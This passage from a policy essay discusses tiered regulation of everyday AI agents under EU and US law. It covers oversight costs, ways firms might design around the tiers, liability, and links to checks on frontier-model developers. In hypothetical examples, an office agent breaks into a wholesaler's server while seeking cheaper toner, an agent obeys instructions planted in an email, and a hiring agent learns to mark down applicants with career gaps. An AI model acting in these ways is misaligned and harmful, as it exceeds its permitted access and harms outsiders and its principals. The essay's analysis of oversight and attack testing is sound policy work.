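She would have to compare groups of applicants to discover that the agent had learned to mark down career gaps, because sampling single actions would not reveal it. Suppose 12 of the 60 applicants have a gap and none of them reaches the top ten. That would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so it is suspicious but not proof. The chance of it happening for three vacancies in a row is below 0.1%, but a firm that fills one post a quarter would need nine months to see that pattern. The integrator could spot a fault in the product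 much sooner by pooling results from its customers, though it might still miss a bias the agent had learned from one firm's managers.

### What current law allows

Much of this could start without a new statute, as long as it stayed voluntary.

| Step | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Firms set limits, delay rejections and sample logs | Allowed now | Allowed now |
| Authorities try out the tiers with volunteers | Allowed now in a sandbox | Allowed now in states with a suitable programme |
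| Industry adopts a code for ordinary agents | Article 95 of the AI Act encourages voluntary codes | Allowed now, with NIST's guidance as a basis |
| Public bodies require the tiers when they buy agents | Allowed now, within procurement law | Allowed now, within procurement law |
| Duties, incident reports and registration become compulsory | New EU legislation, except for high-risk systems | State or federal legislation |
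| A regulator moves agents between tiers | New legislation | New legislation |
| Insurance becomes compulsory | New legislation | New legislation |

Nugteren suggests that the Commission could introduce an autonomy threshold through its power to amend the high-risk list. That would work for recruitment or credit but not for buying toner, which is outside the areas the Commission can add to. Belgium probably could not impose the tiers alone either, because the AI Act largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems. National authorities can already act against an AI system of any class if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but this power does not cover an agent that only wastes its owner's money.

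An American state would currently have more freedom. Even the FRONTIER Act would let states keep their rules for deployers and users, although state duties on integrators might be open to challenge.

### Cost and control of the standards

The cost would burden small firms most. If the manager's time is worth €50 an hour and she checks one log entry a minute, reviewing four samples of 200 entries would cost the Belgian firm about €667 a year. Insurance adds €450, and a €30,000 product test adds €100 if 300 customers share it. The total is €1,217, excluding the time she spends on applications. If the agent saves five hours a week over 46 weeks, it saves €11,500 worth of time, so oversight would cost roughly a tenth of that.

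For an integrator with ten customers, the same test would cost each customer €3,000, and oversight would take more than a third. Such a rule would push small integrators out of the market and leave it to the laboratories. A public fund could pay for a new integrator's tests until it had, say, 100 customers. Sandboxes could also help, since European ones are already generally free for small companies.

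Industry would also write most of the technical standards. Pillsbury advises institutions to get involved early because they may be able to shape the standards before supervisors rely on them. This is sound advice for a bank, but the resulting standards might leave out applicants' interests. Industry engineers should decide technical details such as the format of a log entry, but a public authority should decide how long a rejection must be delayed and how many people an agent may harm before officials step in, because these are political choices. NIST's initiative does not separate technical questions from political ones, which is tolerable only while its guidelines remain voluntary.

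### Designing around the tiers

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. An integrator could split one broad agent into three limited ones, or split a purchase into 120 payments of €500. Regulators can address both by counting all agents that act together for one user as a single agent, much as the Commission's draft guidelines do for linked systems with a high-risk purpose. More subtly, an integrator could call an email a "draft" but send it automatically after five seconds, so the test should be whether a person has a realistic chance to stop it.

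Some avoidance would be welcome, because an integrator that escaped the broad tier by removing the agent's access to payments would have made the agent less dangerous. Under the AI Act's present classes, an integrator can often escape stricter rules by editing its terms of service, without changing the agent at all.

### Leaving everyday agents to liability and consumer law

The best argument against the regime is that most everyday mistakes hurt the business that chose the agent. A firm that loses €60,000 on chairs will set a limit without the state requiring it, and it knows better than a regulator what the limit should be. Courts can deal with the rest case by case, and legislators would avoid fixing rules for a technology that changes every few months.

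This is largely convincing when a company is spending its own money. The law should require the payment tool to have a limit but let the business choose the amount, even €50,000. Consumers need firmer protection, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would make them choose when an agent must ask for confirmation.

The argument is much weaker for people who never chose the agent. The rejected applicant doesn't know what went wrong, the harm to her is hard to value, and she would need the firm's records to prove it. The owner of a damaged server may not know whose agent broke in. Liability gives businesses little reason to be careful when their victims rarely sue. The compulsory parts of the regime should therefore concentrate on harm to outsiders, through the wait before a rejection, limits on access, logs and incident reports. A purchasing agent that can hurt only its owner could be left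 almost entirely to contract law.

### Joining the regime to the verification of frontier developers

The office agent runs on a laboratory's model, so its safety depends partly on tests that neither the integrator nor an ordinary product tester can perform. An IVO, or an outside evaluator under the Code of Practice, could measure how often the model obeys instructions planted in an email. The integrator's tester would start from that result and check whether the payment limit holds when the model is deceived. The laboratory would announce each new version before release, and the tester would repeat a fixed set of attacks on the agents in the broad tier.

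Information should also travel in the other direction. Suppose 30 integrators use the same model and each sees two strange payments in a month. None would be alarmed by two, but 60 cases involving the same model would suggest a problem at the laboratory. Current European rules make such a pattern hard to detect. Nugteren notes that model providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, each from its own logs. A common incident number and a field for the model version would let officials match the two sets of reports. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary could receive the same data from the states.

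National authorities would have to refer some incidents to the body that supervises the laboratory. If the office agent broke into a wholesaler's server while looking for cheaper toner, the national authority could switch off the agent's network access within hours. But the authority could not tell whether the integrator had configured the agent badly or the model had begun to do this everywhere. It should send the case and the logs to the laboratory's supervisor at once, and the other integrators that use the model should receive a warning the same day.
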